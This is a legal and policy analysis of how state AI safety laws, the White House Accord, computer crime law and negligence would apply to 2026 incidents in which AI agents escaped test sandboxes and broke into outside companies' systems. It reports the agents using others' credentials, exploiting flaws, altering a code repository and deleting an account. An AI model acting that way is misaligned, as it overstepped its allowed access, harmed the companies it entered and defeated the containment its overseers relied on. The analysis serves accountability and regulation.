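The 2026 incidents involving Anthropic's models and the Medicare agent fit the deception category less well. Anthropic's models already had an open connection, so they did not have to deceive Anthropic to reach the internet. The Medicare agent ignored a refusal from the Australian government's portal, which was not one of OpenAI's controls. The May and June escapes at OpenAI may fit about as well as the July attack does, because the category does not require harm to anyone outside the company.

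On the hypothetical facts, a developer could therefore conclude in good faith that it had nothing to report. The answer would be the same in New York and Illinois because they use the same four categories.

### Deadlines and penalties

The states differ in how quickly a developer must report and in the consequences of not reporting. The Illinois details come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and New York's deadline also appears in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026).

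| | California | New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | 72 hours from having facts that support such a belief |
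| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |

In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

OpenAI discovered its connection to Hugging Face on 20 July. If the intrusion had been reportable, California's deadline would have been 4 August, and a 72-hour rule would have required a report by 23 July. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July, so neither deadline would have made much difference. Deadlines would matter more for an incident that a developer prefers to keep quiet.

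The penalties are small for companies of this size. OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on its review of past incidents, so California's maximum penalty for one violation equals about two days of that spending.

None of these statutes requires the developer to warn the company whose systems its model entered, and the public cannot obtain the reports through freedom-of-information requests. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits under their statutes, and in California only the attorney general can seek the penalties. A victim therefore has to rely on ordinary civil law, where California's AB 316 prevents a defendant from using the AI's autonomy as a defence.

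### When a company breaks its own promise

A large developer can also violate these laws by failing to follow its own framework, even without a reportable incident. This may be the better basis for enforcement after an intrusion like the hypothetical one.

Whether a containment failure counts as a violation depends largely on what the developer promised in its framework. If it promised to test dangerous models only in environments with no route to the internet, an escape through a supporting service is good evidence of a violation. A promise to use "appropriate isolation" gives the attorney general far less to enforce, so the law gives companies a reason to write vaguely. They can also weaken a promise later if they publish the change and a justification within 30 days. Because the frameworks are about catastrophic risk, a developer could also argue that an ordinary lapse in a test environment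 falls outside what it promised.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said that the model had reached that risk level and that OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place. OpenAI disputes the group's reading of the framework, so a court would have to decide what the framework meant before it could decide whether OpenAI had broken the law.

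SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. In July, OpenAI described its test environment as "highly isolated". To challenge that description under this rule, the attorney general would have to show that it was a statement about catastrophic risk, and that the exception for statements made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances did not apply.

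Employees may be the most likely source of evidence of violations. SB 53 protects those whose job is to assess or address the risk of critical safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred and report it to the attorney general.

### What California did after the intrusions

An official from the state's emergency office told a hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The site also reported that the law did not cover the Anthropic and Meta intrusions or the German wiki episode. OpenAI did, however, file a report about the wiki episode under the EU's rules.

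No penalty case or incident report under SB 53 over the 2026 intrusions is publicly known. Incident reports are confidential, so the lack of known reports is only weak evidence that none exists. From January 2027, the emergency office must publish a yearly summary that does not name companies. The Alabama attorney general's subpoena to OpenAI is a separate matter.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law the company had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The proposal, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, would require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face intrusion fits that description well, and the requirement has no injury or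 billion-dollar threshold. But the quoted wording does not mention reporting to the state or warning the victim, and a useful amendment would need to require both.

According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, lawmakers deliberately raised the threshold while SB 53 was passing through the legislature, narrowing some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". They also dropped independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, thinks the veto was a mistake. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs."

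There is a case for a fairly high reporting threshold, because developers run so many tests that an office receiving a report of every odd network request would soon stop reading them. But a rule limited to unauthorised entry into somebody else's systems would produce a manageable number of reports. Anthropic found seven such runs when it searched hundreds of millions of transcripts.

In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend the law as a first step that lets companies design their own safeguards while government checks their claims. They also conclude that California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. A lack of such information is a serious problem for this approach, because officials cannot check claims about incidents they don't know about.

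### Illinois's independent audits

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of AI developers. A large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the audit's result.

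The auditor can see whatever it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, though the developer may require it to read them on the premises and take no copies. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls in detail. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. It must also give the state access to the report on request, but may redact that version too.

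The audit covers the part of the Act on frameworks and published reports. Incident reporting is in a different part, so the auditor does not have to search for incidents the developer should have reported. The auditor may still find some, because the framework must explain how the developer identifies incidents.

It is uncertain whether such an audit would have caught the open connection in Anthropic's test range. An auditor who only read documents would have seen that the range was supposed to be offline, but finding the fault would have required testing the connection. The Act requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards and best practices, but the standards for AI agents are still too general to establish whether an auditor must run such a test.

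Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have together created a de facto national standard. The claim is fair for frameworks and incident reports. A developer that operates in Illinois will probably also commission one audit for the whole company, since separate controls for one state would make little sense.

### The White House Accord

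The federal government has relied on persuasion. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary system for examining advanced models before their public release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The administration has kept the system's rules private, and Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that critics worry the secrecy could give some companies a head start. Examining a model shortly before release would also be too late to prevent an escape during its development.

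On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It has four layers:

- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and that staff fix any problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
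- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and oversees the fixes.

The first layer deals with containment more directly than any of the state laws. The text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), commits each company to ensure that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Under a literal reading, a signatory violates this commitment if its model breaks into another company's systems, even if no one is harmed.

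But nobody can enforce the Accord. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that it imposes no penalties, names no agency to supervise it and sets no technical standard for the auditors. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The four layers also include no duty to tell the government or a victim about an incident, since the reports go to the company's own board.

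The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that by 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for implementing the controls. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

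The auditors will therefore start up to a month before agreed minimum standards exist. That is tolerable if they spend January learning how each company's systems work, but it would be a bad sign if any of them declared the controls adequate that month.

The Accord could gain legal force indirectly. State law requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices". If a company's framework commits it to the Accord's minimum standards and the company breaks that commitment, California's attorney general can seek a penalty. The FTC could also bring a deception claim against a company that falsely told the public it had hired an auditor.

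### Proposals in Congress

The Accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would go much further. It would create a programme in the Department of Energy to test the most advanced models for loss of control and other dangers. Developers would have to take part before deploying these models, and would face fines of at least $1 million a day for breaking the rules.

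Supporters of compulsory testing argue that a company with a product to sell should not be the only judge of whether it is safe. The Energy Department also has laboratories accustomed to secret and dangerous work. Critics reply that waiting for government tests would slow American companies while foreign competitors carried on, and that large firms could bear the cost more easily than small ones. A ban on deployment also leaves a gap in containment, because a developer can still run a badly isolated test. Government testers would need secure environments too, as the British institute's experience in July showed.

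Other proposals would limit what the states can do. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, but the idea still has supporters, who argue that companies should not have to follow 50 different sets of rules. That argument has some force for AI law in general, but much less for these three statutes, which share their main definitions almost word for word. Opponents object that Congress would remove binding state duties before agreeing on any of its own.

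SB 53 already gives way to any federal law that overrides it. It also lets California accept a report under federal rules in place of a state report, if the federal rules are at least as strict. Illinois would also require independent audits. The Accord could not qualify in either state because it requires no incident reports. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

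## US computer crime law: can a company be guilty of an intrusion it did not intend?

The new state AI laws mostly do not cover the intrusions of 2026, but breaking into computers has been a federal crime since the 1980s. A company can be guilty under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) even if it did not intend the damage. The law is much harder to apply when nobody at the company intended the break-in itself, and on the public evidence, nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic did.

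### The mental element of each offence

Four of the offences in the U.S. Code's *Fraud and related activity in connection with computers* could plausibly apply to an escaped agent. They concern "protected" computers, which in practice means almost any machine connected to the internet.

| Offence | Mental element for the entry | Mental element for the harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obtaining information, (a)(2) | "intentionally accesses" | None, and no damage needed |
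| Intentional damage, (a)(5)(A) | "knowingly causes the transmission" of a program or command; no access needed | "intentionally causes damage" |
| Reckless damage, (a)(5)(B) | "intentionally accesses" | "recklessly causes damage" |
| Damage and loss, (a)(5)(C) | "intentionally accesses" | None, but there must be both damage and loss |

Damage means impairing the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system. Copying a file does not obviously count, but deleting one does. A prosecutor could probably show damage in the main incidents, since OpenAI's agents altered a private code repository at Hugging Face and Claude Opus 4.7 deleted a user account at the company it attacked.

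The maximum sentence for a first offence depends on the defendant's state of mind. If the harm is serious enough, such as a loss of at least $5,000 in a year, intentional damage carries up to ten years in prison and reckless damage up to five. Damage without proven intent or recklessness carries up to one year. A company would pay a fine instead.

The intentional damage offence does not mention access, and a developer that launches agents knows they will send commands to other machines. But the prosecutor would also have to prove that the developer meant to cause the damage, which is even harder than proving that it meant to gain access.

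### The recklessness argument

Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), three lawyers at Ballard Spahr, think the Act's reckless damage offence may already cover these cases. In *AI Gone Rogue*, they argue that a company could be disregarding a known risk if it sets a highly capable model to exploit software flaws, deliberately disables the safeguards and leaves it even a restricted internet connection.

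The evidence of recklessness is stronger now than when they wrote on 3 August, because OpenAI has since disclosed the warnings its staff saw in May and June.

In this offence, "recklessly" describes the damage, while the access must still be intentional. Suppose a company tells an agent to enter a competitor's server and copy a price list, and the agent wrecks the database in the process. The offence fits well because the company intended the access and was arguably reckless about the damage. In the Hugging Face case, any recklessness concerned whether agents would get in at all, which the offence does not cover.

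Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, quotes the view of Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, that only the first company to suffer such an incident could say it did not know its models might behave this way. After several incidents, the next one would be "at a minimum knowing". That is a fair point about knowledge, but in 1986 Congress deliberately raised the standard for access from "knowingly" to "intentionally". The Senate report on the change said the new word was meant to exclude mistaken, inadvertent and careless access. A company can also know that agents sometimes escape without knowing that a particular agent will enter a particular company's server.

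Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing in September that the reports on the intrusion would read like an indictment if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". Ohm is right about the conduct, but the substitution also adds the intent that is otherwise missing. An employee who used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face would have intended to do so, and the law could attribute that intent to OpenAI.

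### Whose intention counts

A corporation is liable under federal criminal law for crimes its employees commit within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit. A prosecutor therefore normally has to find a person with the required state of mind. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* warns that existing law may be inadequate for agentic AI, because a guilty state of mind usually separates a crime from an innocent act.

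A prosecutor might try to combine what several employees knew or intended. In 1987 a federal appeals court let a jury add together what different employees of the Bank of New England knew. That approach would help in a case against OpenAI, where different teams saw different warnings, but it would show only that the company knew of earlier escapes. Courts have been much more reluctant to find that a company intended something when no single employee did.

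The agents' written reasoning doesn't supply the missing intent either, even where an agent recognised that its target was real or outside its task. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the appeals court called an AI shopping assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The law firm ZwillGen reads this to mean that an AI agent cannot intentionally access a computer. If so, the agent has no intent that a court could attribute to the company.

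Anthropic's staff did intend an attack, since they told their models to break into named targets, but they believed that the targets were fictional and the network was closed. A person who makes that mistake intends to enter a practice machine, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove intent to enter a stranger's computer.

If employees see an agent working inside another company's server and decide to let it finish, a prosecutor could argue that the access from then on is intentional. OpenAI says it learned of the Hugging Face intrusion only after it had ended. As developers monitor more of their tests live, employees will be more likely to see an intrusion in progress, and one who lets it continue to see what the agent does next could make the company criminally liable.

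### Morris, Porsche and Van Buren

Schneier on Security asks why prosecutors haven't charged OpenAI and how the case differs from the Morris worm, which it describes as another experiment that escaped the lab. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released the worm, a self-copying program, onto the early internet in 1988. It copied itself much faster than he expected and crashed computers across the country. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a federal appeals court upheld his conviction, holding that prosecutors did not have to prove that he intended the damage.

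Cohen and colleagues cite *Morris* because the worm spread without further direction from its creator. The case supports two parts of their argument: a person can be guilty of accessing a computer through a program that runs on its own, and can be guilty without meaning any harm. But Morris wrote and released the worm to enter other people's machines by guessing passwords and exploiting flaws, and only the scale of the disruption was accidental. OpenAI's staff did not intend the entry itself, and *Morris* does not help a prosecutor overcome that lack of intent.

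*Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021) has the same limit, because Porsche chose to send the software update to its customers' cars. According to Cohen and colleagues, a federal trial court in Georgia found intent adequately alleged where Porsche had accessed a car's system through a remote update that caused unintended damage. The ruling is also a weak precedent, because at that stage a court assumes the claimant's allegations are true, and a trial court's decision does not bind other courts.

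The Supreme Court's main decision on the Act, *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), concerned authorisation. A Georgia police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use. The court held, by six votes to three, that he had not exceeded his authorised access. Under that ruling, authorisation depends on whether the relevant part of the computer is open to the user, even if the user's reason for looking is improper.

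This makes one element easier to prove against a developer. Agents that got in with other people's credentials and unknown software flaws had plainly passed a closed gate, and OpenAI could not defend the access by pointing to the good purpose of its research, since purpose does not decide the question. *Van Buren* does not address the developer's intention, though, and the majority worried that a broad reading of a criminal statute would cover ordinary conduct. A court that shares this worry is unlikely to stretch "intentionally" to cover carelessness.

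### The civil claim

Anyone who suffers damage or loss "by reason of a violation" can sue the violator. The claimant only has to show that its case is more likely true than not, but it must prove the same elements as a prosecutor, including intentional access.

The financial threshold is low. Loss includes the reasonable cost of responding to an intrusion, assessing the damage and restoring systems, as well as revenue lost when a service is interrupted. Hugging Face's clean-up would easily pass $5,000 in a year. A claimant can also qualify without that much loss if the conduct:

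- impaired someone's medical care;
- injured someone physically;
- threatened public health or safety;
- damaged a federal computer used for justice, defence or national security.

A claimant who qualifies only through the $5,000 threshold can recover only economic damages, so they would get nothing for distress if an AI agent had read their private messages.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that victims could sue on theories of recklessness or foreseeability. Foreseeability is a concept from negligence, and the Act expressly bars claims for the "negligent design or manufacture" of hardware, software or firmware. Congress added that exclusion in 2001, after laptop owners used the Act to sue Toshiba over faulty disk controllers. The exclusion would probably defeat a claim that OpenAI designed its sandbox badly. It might not cover a claim that staff should have stopped the test in June, because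 that claim is about how OpenAI ran its systems, but the claimant would still have to prove intentional access.

California's anti-hacking law may suit claimants better, and Kajunju's argument in particular, because it covers a person who "knowingly" causes access without permission. On 29 September, a New York non-profit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging a breach of that law. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the group wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from unauthorised access and does not seek damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

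Hugging Face is not a party to the lawsuit. The group bases its right to sue on the staff time and money it diverted to deal with the hack. Its complaint also relies on AB 316, a California law that bars defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy, but the group still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly.

### When a user's agent enters against a site's wishes

In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the access was deliberate, but the parties disputed who had made it. In August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted a temporary ban on Perplexity's assistant, attributing the access to the customers.

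The Act's offences apply to "whoever" accesses a computer, and the Ninth Circuit reasoned that this word does not include software. The court also applied the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. It was concerned that Amazon's reading could make it a crime for ordinary people to shop with an AI agent.

McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the decision but stresses that it is narrow. It covers only "access", on the evidence before the court, and leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort (the law of civil wrongs, such as negligence). The decision also distinguishes *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, where the same court held in 2016 that a company broke the Act by continuing to use Facebook accounts, with their owners' permission, after Facebook had told it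 to stop. On 18 August, according to FindLaw (2026), Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, but *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place on 10 September. The ruling concerns only a temporary ban, and the case has gone back to the trial court, where Amazon could still win on other grounds.

Amazon can also still set rules for its customers through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's article, asks whether this leaves the customers exposed instead. That would be odd, since they may not know what the assistant is doing or what the terms prohibit.

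The result is odder if the agent does something the customer never asked for. Suppose a shopping assistant cannot complete a purchase and exploits a flaw in the shop's website to get it through. If the customer is the one who accessed the site, the customer intended only to buy something, and on the court's reasoning the provider did not access the site at all. Nobody would then have committed the offence, even though an intrusion took place.

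In *AI Agents and the CFAA*, the law professor Orin Kerr (2026) proposes a test that handles part of this better. Under this test, someone using another person's credentials shares that person's authorisation only while acting on their behalf as their legal agent. Exploiting the flaw would be unauthorised because it would fall outside the customer's permission, but the test does not establish intent.

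A developer running its own test cannot blame a customer for what the agent did. If an agent is a tool, OpenAI is the most obvious candidate for its user, so the company's better defence is that it did not intend the access.

### Enforcement since June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June, more than a month before the Hugging Face intrusion. Section 4 directs the attorney general to prioritise enforcing the CFAA and the laws on identity fraud and wire fraud against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer". The section specifically includes using AI agents to take data unlawfully for later criminal use.

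Cohen and colleagues overstate the order's effect when they say that it and the incidents create exposure that did not exist a few months earlier. A president can tell prosecutors which cases to bring first but cannot change what they must prove, and the order's word "illegally" refers to existing offences. The wording also seems aimed at people who use AI to commit crimes, rather than developers that lose control of it.

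The Justice Department's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, a charging policy last updated in May 2022, is another obstacle to prosecution. Prosecutors will not charge a defendant with access without authorisation unless the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made it unauthorised. They should also decline cases of good-faith security research. OpenAI's test would not obviously qualify, because such research must be carried out in a way designed to avoid harm, and nobody was studying Hugging Face's security on its behalf. The policy gives defendants no enforceable rights and does not bind the states.

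Leonard Bailey, who used to head the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge" for these hacks under the current statute. The Los Angeles Times reports that FBI director Kash Patel suggested to Congress in September that the bureau would pursue people who create models to commit crimes. By early December, no federal charge against a developer was publicly known, and the Justice Department had not announced that it was declining to bring one.

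In November, federal prosecutors announced the indictment of three people accused of using AI to imitate executives' voices and faces and steal about $129 million, according to The Korea Times' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs, attorneys* (2026). The charges were wire fraud, aggravated identity theft and money laundering, so the case does not test the CFAA.

The states have gone further. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, but International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* describes a civil case based on public nuisance and unfair competition. Two days later, Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, confirmed a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other AI companies over agents that allegedly entered banks' networks. Soha's *Arizona điều tra OpenAI về AI agent tự hành* (2026) reports that Mayes has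 not decided whether to bring charges under Arizona law.

### The UK Computer Misuse Act

British law has much the same gap. Section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 applies to a person who makes a computer perform a function "with intent to secure access" to a program or data, as HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox who reports and who answers* (2026) explains. The person must also know that the access is unauthorised. Section 3, which covers acts that impair a computer, accepts recklessness about the impairment but still requires the defendant to know that the act was unauthorised, as does the equivalent Australian offence. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) therefore asks whether Parliament should make it a crime to recklessly or negligently release a system that can cause real harm to other people's computers.

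## How a US court would judge negligence

A negligence claim does not depend on intent, so it avoids the main obstacle in computer crime law. If an escaped agent entered a company's systems, the company would only have to prove that duty, breach, causation and damage were each more likely than not. Each state has its own negligence law, made mostly by judges. California's matters most because OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco. Courts have decided very little about developers of general-purpose models, so both sides would argue largely from older cases about barges, gas leaks and office email.

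### Duty and purely financial loss

A developer, like everyone else, has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage their property. As van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), a company owes this duty even without a contract, to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. They think a developer could plausibly be liable if researchers testing a model asked it to write a computer worm, which then escaped through a flaw in the company's containment and damaged property worldwide. This published example also makes it harder for a developer to argue, two years later, that nobody could have expected an escape from a test.

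The type of loss is a bigger obstacle, because negligence law usually does not compensate financial losses that occur without injury to the claimant's body or property. When a gas storage well near Los Angeles leaked for months in 2015 and 2016, thousands of residents moved out and local businesses lost customers. The California Supreme Court held in 2019 that the businesses could not recover their lost income from the gas company, partly because it saw no clear limit to such liability. Courts do normally compensate financial losses that result from damage to the claimant's own property.

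A company that has suffered an intrusion therefore needs to show that the agent damaged something. Hugging Face could point to the code repository that agents altered and the machines they took over, and claim the cost of rebuilding as a result of that damage. OpenAI would answer that Hugging Face still has the data that agents copied, and that it spent much of the money on investigation. Each side could cite an insurance case. In 2000 a federal court in Arizona treated the loss of a computer's programming as physical damage, but in 2003 a federal appeals court held that damaged data was not tangible property. Both cases depended on the wording of a policy, so neither settles the question for negligence.

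In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former employee had sent six rounds of critical emails to as many as 35,000 Intel staff, and Intel had spent time trying to block them. The California Supreme Court rejected Intel's claim because the emails had neither damaged nor impaired its computers. Although the claim was for trespass, Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, cites the case in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) as evidence of a wider gap in tort law. If a model repeatedly enters a company's database without causing tangible harm, the company may spend heavily on understanding the threat and protecting itself, and have no remedy. Organisations whose data was only read by AI agents in 2026 could be in this position.

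A contract may offer a way around the rule. OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, so its account terms might support a separate claim, but they might also limit what either company can recover.

### Breach and the Hand formula

Ramakrishnan quotes the instruction a California jury would get, which defines negligence as a failure to use reasonable care and requires jurors to decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. Lawyers and judges often organise their arguments with Judge Learned Hand's formula, which comes from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard. Under the formula, a defendant is careless if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Since few precautions remove a risk completely, it is more useful to compare a precaution's burden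 with the expected loss it would prevent.

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to delay a hacking test for ten days while it rebuilds the sandbox. The delay would cost $2 million in staff time and idle computers, and an escape would cost outsiders $20 million. All these figures are invented.

| Precaution and circumstances | Cost | Chance of harmful escape | Expected loss prevented | Careless to omit it? |
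| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rebuild the sandbox, no earlier escape | $2 million | Falls from 6% to 1% | $1 million | No |
| Rebuild the sandbox, after an earlier escape | $2 million | Falls from 30% to 5% | $5 million | Yes |
| Disconnect one service from the internet, no earlier escape | $100,000 | Falls from 6% to 2% | $800,000 | Yes |

The first two rows differ only in what the developer knows. An earlier escape raises the probability that a careful company would assign to another one, so a delay that was optional becomes necessary. The third row shows that the choice of precaution matters, because the claimant can choose which omission to complain about and will usually look for a cheap precaution that would have worked.

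Nobody has reliable figures for any of this, so the formula is more useful for organising the argument than for settling it. The loss should include harm to everyone the developer could foreseeably injure, not just to the company that sues. But the developer can count its test's public benefit as part of the burden, which Ramakrishnan considers an advantage of negligence over stricter forms of liability. That benefit is a good argument against abandoning safety tests but a weak one against postponing a test for ten days.

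### Custom, standards and the company's own rules

A developer could also argue that it tested its models much as its competitors did. Courts treat industry custom as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive evidence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost two coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. Working radio receivers would have picked up the storm warning, but most tug owners did not supply them. Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, because the sets were cheap and available and a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

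The case suits AI testing well because a handful of companies run these tests, and several used the same contractor. Even if they all followed the same bad practice, that would not make it reasonable. A claimant would still need evidence that a better practice was practical, but could find it outside the AI industry. Researchers who study malicious software, for example, commonly run it on machines with no route to the internet.

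Failing to follow published standards hurts a developer's case more than following them helps it. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts generally treat a failure to follow safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, while compliance with regulations is usually necessary but not sufficient. Courts judge conduct by what was reasonable at the time, so someone suing over the summer's intrusions could use the American practices of October only to support an expert's opinion about what careful companies already knew that summer.

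A company's own policies are also evidence. California courts have long let juries consider a defendant's safety rules, though breaking one is not automatically negligence. If it were, a company could reduce its legal exposure by promising less. Staff advice can be even more damaging because it shows that someone had identified the missing precaution and thought it worthwhile. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

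### The arguments for and against OpenAI

OpenAI would first argue that the agents exploited unknown software flaws. Reasonable care does not require perfect security, and OpenAI had more than one control, including an outbound block that worked. Its staff also repaired the compromised service after the July outage, and OpenAI could fairly ask a jury not to judge them by what people learned later.

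The claimant would focus on the decisions to let the run continue on 27 June and to resume cyber evaluations on 7 July with a service that could still reach the internet. By 7 July, staff had seen agents find and use flaws in that service, and disconnecting it would have been a fairly small burden.

The July responders did not know about the May warnings, but that excuses them more than it excuses OpenAI. In a civil case, courts generally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work. Even without that rule, a jury could find that a careful company would have made sure one team's report of an escape reached the people repairing the sandbox. On the public evidence, the claimant has the stronger case on breach. That could change if OpenAI's internal records show a good reason for the advice of 27 June.

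Punitive damages would be much harder to obtain. California requires clear and convincing evidence of something like conscious disregard for others' safety, and an officer, director or managing agent of the company must have taken part in or approved the conduct. A mistake by on-call staff would not normally be enough.

### Causation and the victim's own security

The claimant must show that the developer's carelessness caused its loss. Running the test caused the intrusion, but running a test is not careless in itself. Ramakrishnan explains that a claimant who alleges too little safety testing must show that more testing would have prevented the injury, for example because the developer would have added safeguards.

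Some of OpenAI's omissions would help a claimant more than others, because it is easier to prove that they caused the harm. Causation is straightforward if the claim is that OpenAI carelessly left the package service connected to the internet, because agents got out that way. If the claim is that OpenAI carelessly let the run continue in June, OpenAI could argue that stopping it would only have led to the same inadequate repair sooner. For a claim about monitoring, the claimant would have to prove that an alert would have come in time and that staff would have acted on it. OpenAI's own estimate of how early its current monitors would have raised an alert is some evidence on timing.

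Negligence also generally requires that the type of harm was foreseeable, though not the exact way it came about. It is enough that OpenAI could have foreseen that agents trained and instructed to exploit software flaws might exploit somebody else's if they got out. OpenAI did not have to predict that they would enter Hugging Face through its dataset software to learn about an automated scorer. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that foreseeability is pliable, and that judges sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because liability seems unfair. A judge could do so here, though the argument that the harm was unforeseeable looks weak for a hacking test. It would be more plausible for the Medicare agent, which OpenAI was training to find public statistics, unless the right people at OpenAI knew of the similar attempts in May.

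OpenAI could also blame Hugging Face's security. International Business Times UK reports that Hugging Face's reconstruction identified two flaws in the software that processed its datasets. Under California's comparative fault rule, a careless claimant's damages are reduced in proportion to its share of the fault. If the loss was $10 million and the jury found Hugging Face 20% at fault, Hugging Face would recover $8 million. A few states still bar a careless claimant from recovering anything.

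This defence is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's main argument. Both companies ran software with flaws they did not know about, so if an unknown flaw excuses OpenAI, it should excuse Hugging Face too. OpenAI also had warnings that its agents were attacking the service, whereas no public evidence suggests Hugging Face had a comparable warning. The defence would be stronger against the operator of an old, poorly protected system like the Medicare portal.

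### A misconfigured test range and an outside contractor

Breach is easier to prove in the Anthropic cases, although responsibility is harder to divide. The test range was connected to the internet, so getting out did not require discovering a flaw. Trying to contact an outside address before the first run would have taken almost no effort. Under the Hand formula, even a small chance of an intrusion would justify that check.

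Anthropic would reply that it had hired a specialist and believed the range was offline. Someone who hires an independent contractor is generally not liable for the contractor's carelessness, because the contractor controls how it does the work. But this rule does not protect a hirer from liability for its own carelessness, and Anthropic was itself responsible for the inaccurate prompt and the missing monitoring.

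California's peculiar risk doctrine makes an exception for dangerous work. If a job is likely to injure others unless someone takes special precautions, the hirer can be liable to bystanders when the contractor fails to take them, even if the hirer chose the contractor carefully. A test that instructs models to break into computers, with some of the models' safeguards removed, seems a good candidate for this exception. The open connection was also part of what made the work dangerous, unlike a car crash that a contractor's employee causes while driving to lunch.

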